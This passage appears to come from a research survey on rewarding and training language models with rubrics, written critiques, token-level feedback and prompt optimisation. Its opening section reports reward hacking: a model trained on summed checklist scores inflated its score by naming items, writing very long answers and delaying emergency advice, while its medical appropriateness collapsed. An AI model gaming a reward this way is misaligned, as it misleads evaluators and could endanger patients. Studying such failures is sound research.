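*Rubrics as Rewards* favoured one overall score over a sum of separate scores, but explained little of the difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies that difference by keeping the checklist items fixed and changing only how they combine into a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the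 score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were absent from training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Item scores added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One judge score with the checklist in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
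| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on a single judge score beat training on the sum of the checklist items by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage. Training on the sum raised the score that researchers usually report but more than halved appropriateness. When the grading model and a second model compared answers without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum in about 66% and 94% of cases, respectively.

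When item scores are summed, easy items can make up for a missed important one. Suppose a checklist has one critical item worth 3 points, telling the patient to call an ambulance, and eight minor items worth 1 point each. Answer A satisfies the critical item and two minor ones about the emergency, for 5 points. Answer B misses the critical item but satisfies seven minor ones, for 7 points.

If the points are added up, A scores 5 out of 11 and B scores 7. The items can instead be grouped, with the critical item and the two minor ones about the emergency in one group and the other six split into two groups of three. If a group earns points only when the answer satisfies every item in it, A still scores 5, but B scores 3 because it completes only one group.

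Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to see how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model behaved as these results would predict. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, it advised calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters.

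Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Training the model to write answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1.

No version of the checklist reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. A simpler method, training the model to imitate a published set of good answers, did better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the best checklist reward. But this training made the model lose some general knowledge, lowering its scores on two multiple-choice tests by more than five points each.

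The effect also depends on the subject. The summed reward lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The single judge score was also better than the summed reward in dialogue. In science, the judge score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups, perhaps because a long list of technical requirements is hard for a judge to weigh at once.

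These results seem to conflict with the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which joint and separate checking were about equally accurate. But the answers in those tests weren't written to score well with the judges. During training, a model produces thousands of answers and learns to do whatever the reward scores too highly, so a small weakness in the scoring can have a large effect. Even so, adding up or averaging the item scores is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

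### Training on written feedback

A reward can show that a sentence is wrong but not how to correct it, so several newer methods train on the written feedback itself. *More Than a Score* (2026) lists ways to do this, including training better critics, turning the feedback into pairs of good and bad answers, and combining it with numerical rewards.

*FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from a program that checks travel plans. For each request, the model writes eight plans, and the program reports what is wrong with each. The model then writes eight revisions of every plan, for 72 plans in all. Training makes the good ones more likely when the model sees only the original request. A separate step trains the model to revise plans using the feedback.

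On the TravelPlanner benchmark, this method raised the share of plans that met every requirement from 65.2% with ordinary GRPO to 68.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 84.2% to 87.4% for Qwen3-14B. GRPO had the same number of attempts, and it still did worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it an extra training update per step to match their method. They didn't test the method with only a verdict in place of the explanations, so we don't know how much the detail helped.

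Learning to revise with feedback doesn't necessarily improve a model's first answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two rounds improved the second answer but hardly changed the first. Training the model to produce its revised answer straight from the question, or to predict the critic's comments, worked better. Full comments led to better models than feedback limited to whether the answer was correct, except when the ordinary two-round method was used on one kind of logic puzzle.

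*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar comparison in mathematics. In the standard method, a larger teacher model scores every token that a student model writes, but the teacher often follows the student's mistakes. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% when it started fresh to 29% when it continued from late in a wrong solution. It could still recognise errors, and 73–81% of the errors it reported were real.

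The researchers therefore had the teacher list the errors in each wrong solution, with a short fix for each. The student kept its solution up to the last error and rewrote the rest using the list, and the researchers used the rewritten part for training. A small Qwen3 student trained this way scored an average of 4.57 points higher on six mathematics tests than one trained with the standard method. The table shows how the result changed with different feedback.

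| Feedback for the rewrite | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Errors, fixes and the correct answer | – |
| Errors and fixes only | −0.85 |
| A generic message that the solution contains errors | −1.46 |
| The correct answer only | −5.90 |

The generic message kept about two-thirds of the gain, similar to the share that a bare verdict produced in some of the refinement experiments. The student presumably still restarted from the last error the teacher found, so the error's location may have helped even when the message was generic. Each version ran only once, and differences of half a point could be chance.

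Giving the student only the correct answer was worse than the standard method. It probably learned to state the answer without working it out.

### Error messages as blame for single tokens

A model can also use feedback to judge its own answer token by token. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." When the same model rereads its answer with the feedback in the prompt, it assigns a much lower probability to the `+ 1`, while its probabilities for most other tokens hardly change.

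The credit for each token $y_t$ is the difference between the two readings:

$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$

where $x$ is the question and $f$ the feedback. A negative value makes the token less likely in future. This locates the error even more precisely than the sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues, and it needs no annotators or separate reward models.

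On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the average credit for that answer, the method still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin. Both the content of the feedback and its precise location therefore seem to help.

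The feedback in these tests could include error messages and failed tests, a correct solution from another of the model's own attempts, or both:

| Feedback | Score after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Tool messages alone did no better than GRPO, though GRPO's 41.2% came after 80 steps. Most of the advantage appeared only when the model could also see a correct solution. Showing it the failed attempt again made the result worse because the model then tended to stick to that attempt, as models often do when they revise their own drafts.

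The method also depends on how well the model interprets feedback. It helped the larger Qwen3 models most, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with it than with GRPO. Combining it with GRPO worked better for the smallest Qwen3 model.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Written feedback can also improve a system without training the model. In *GEPA* (2025), a reflective prompt evolution method, a language model reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the system's prompt. The model receives both a score and the evaluation's text output, such as compiler messages. If the system has several parts, the feedback can be specific to one of them. The method then tests the new prompts and keeps promising ones for further changes.

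Feedback quality matters here as well. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a similar method for conversations, and its tests suggest that structured feedback helps more than repeatedly rewriting the prompt. The method tolerated some false evaluations but became less effective when the researchers reversed 60% of all evaluations.

A prompt can also become too specific to the errors that produced it. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to an AI agent that works in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first set of tasks and to 195 after a second. Much of the new text was lessons named after individual tasks, and the additions from the first set made the agent worse on later tasks.
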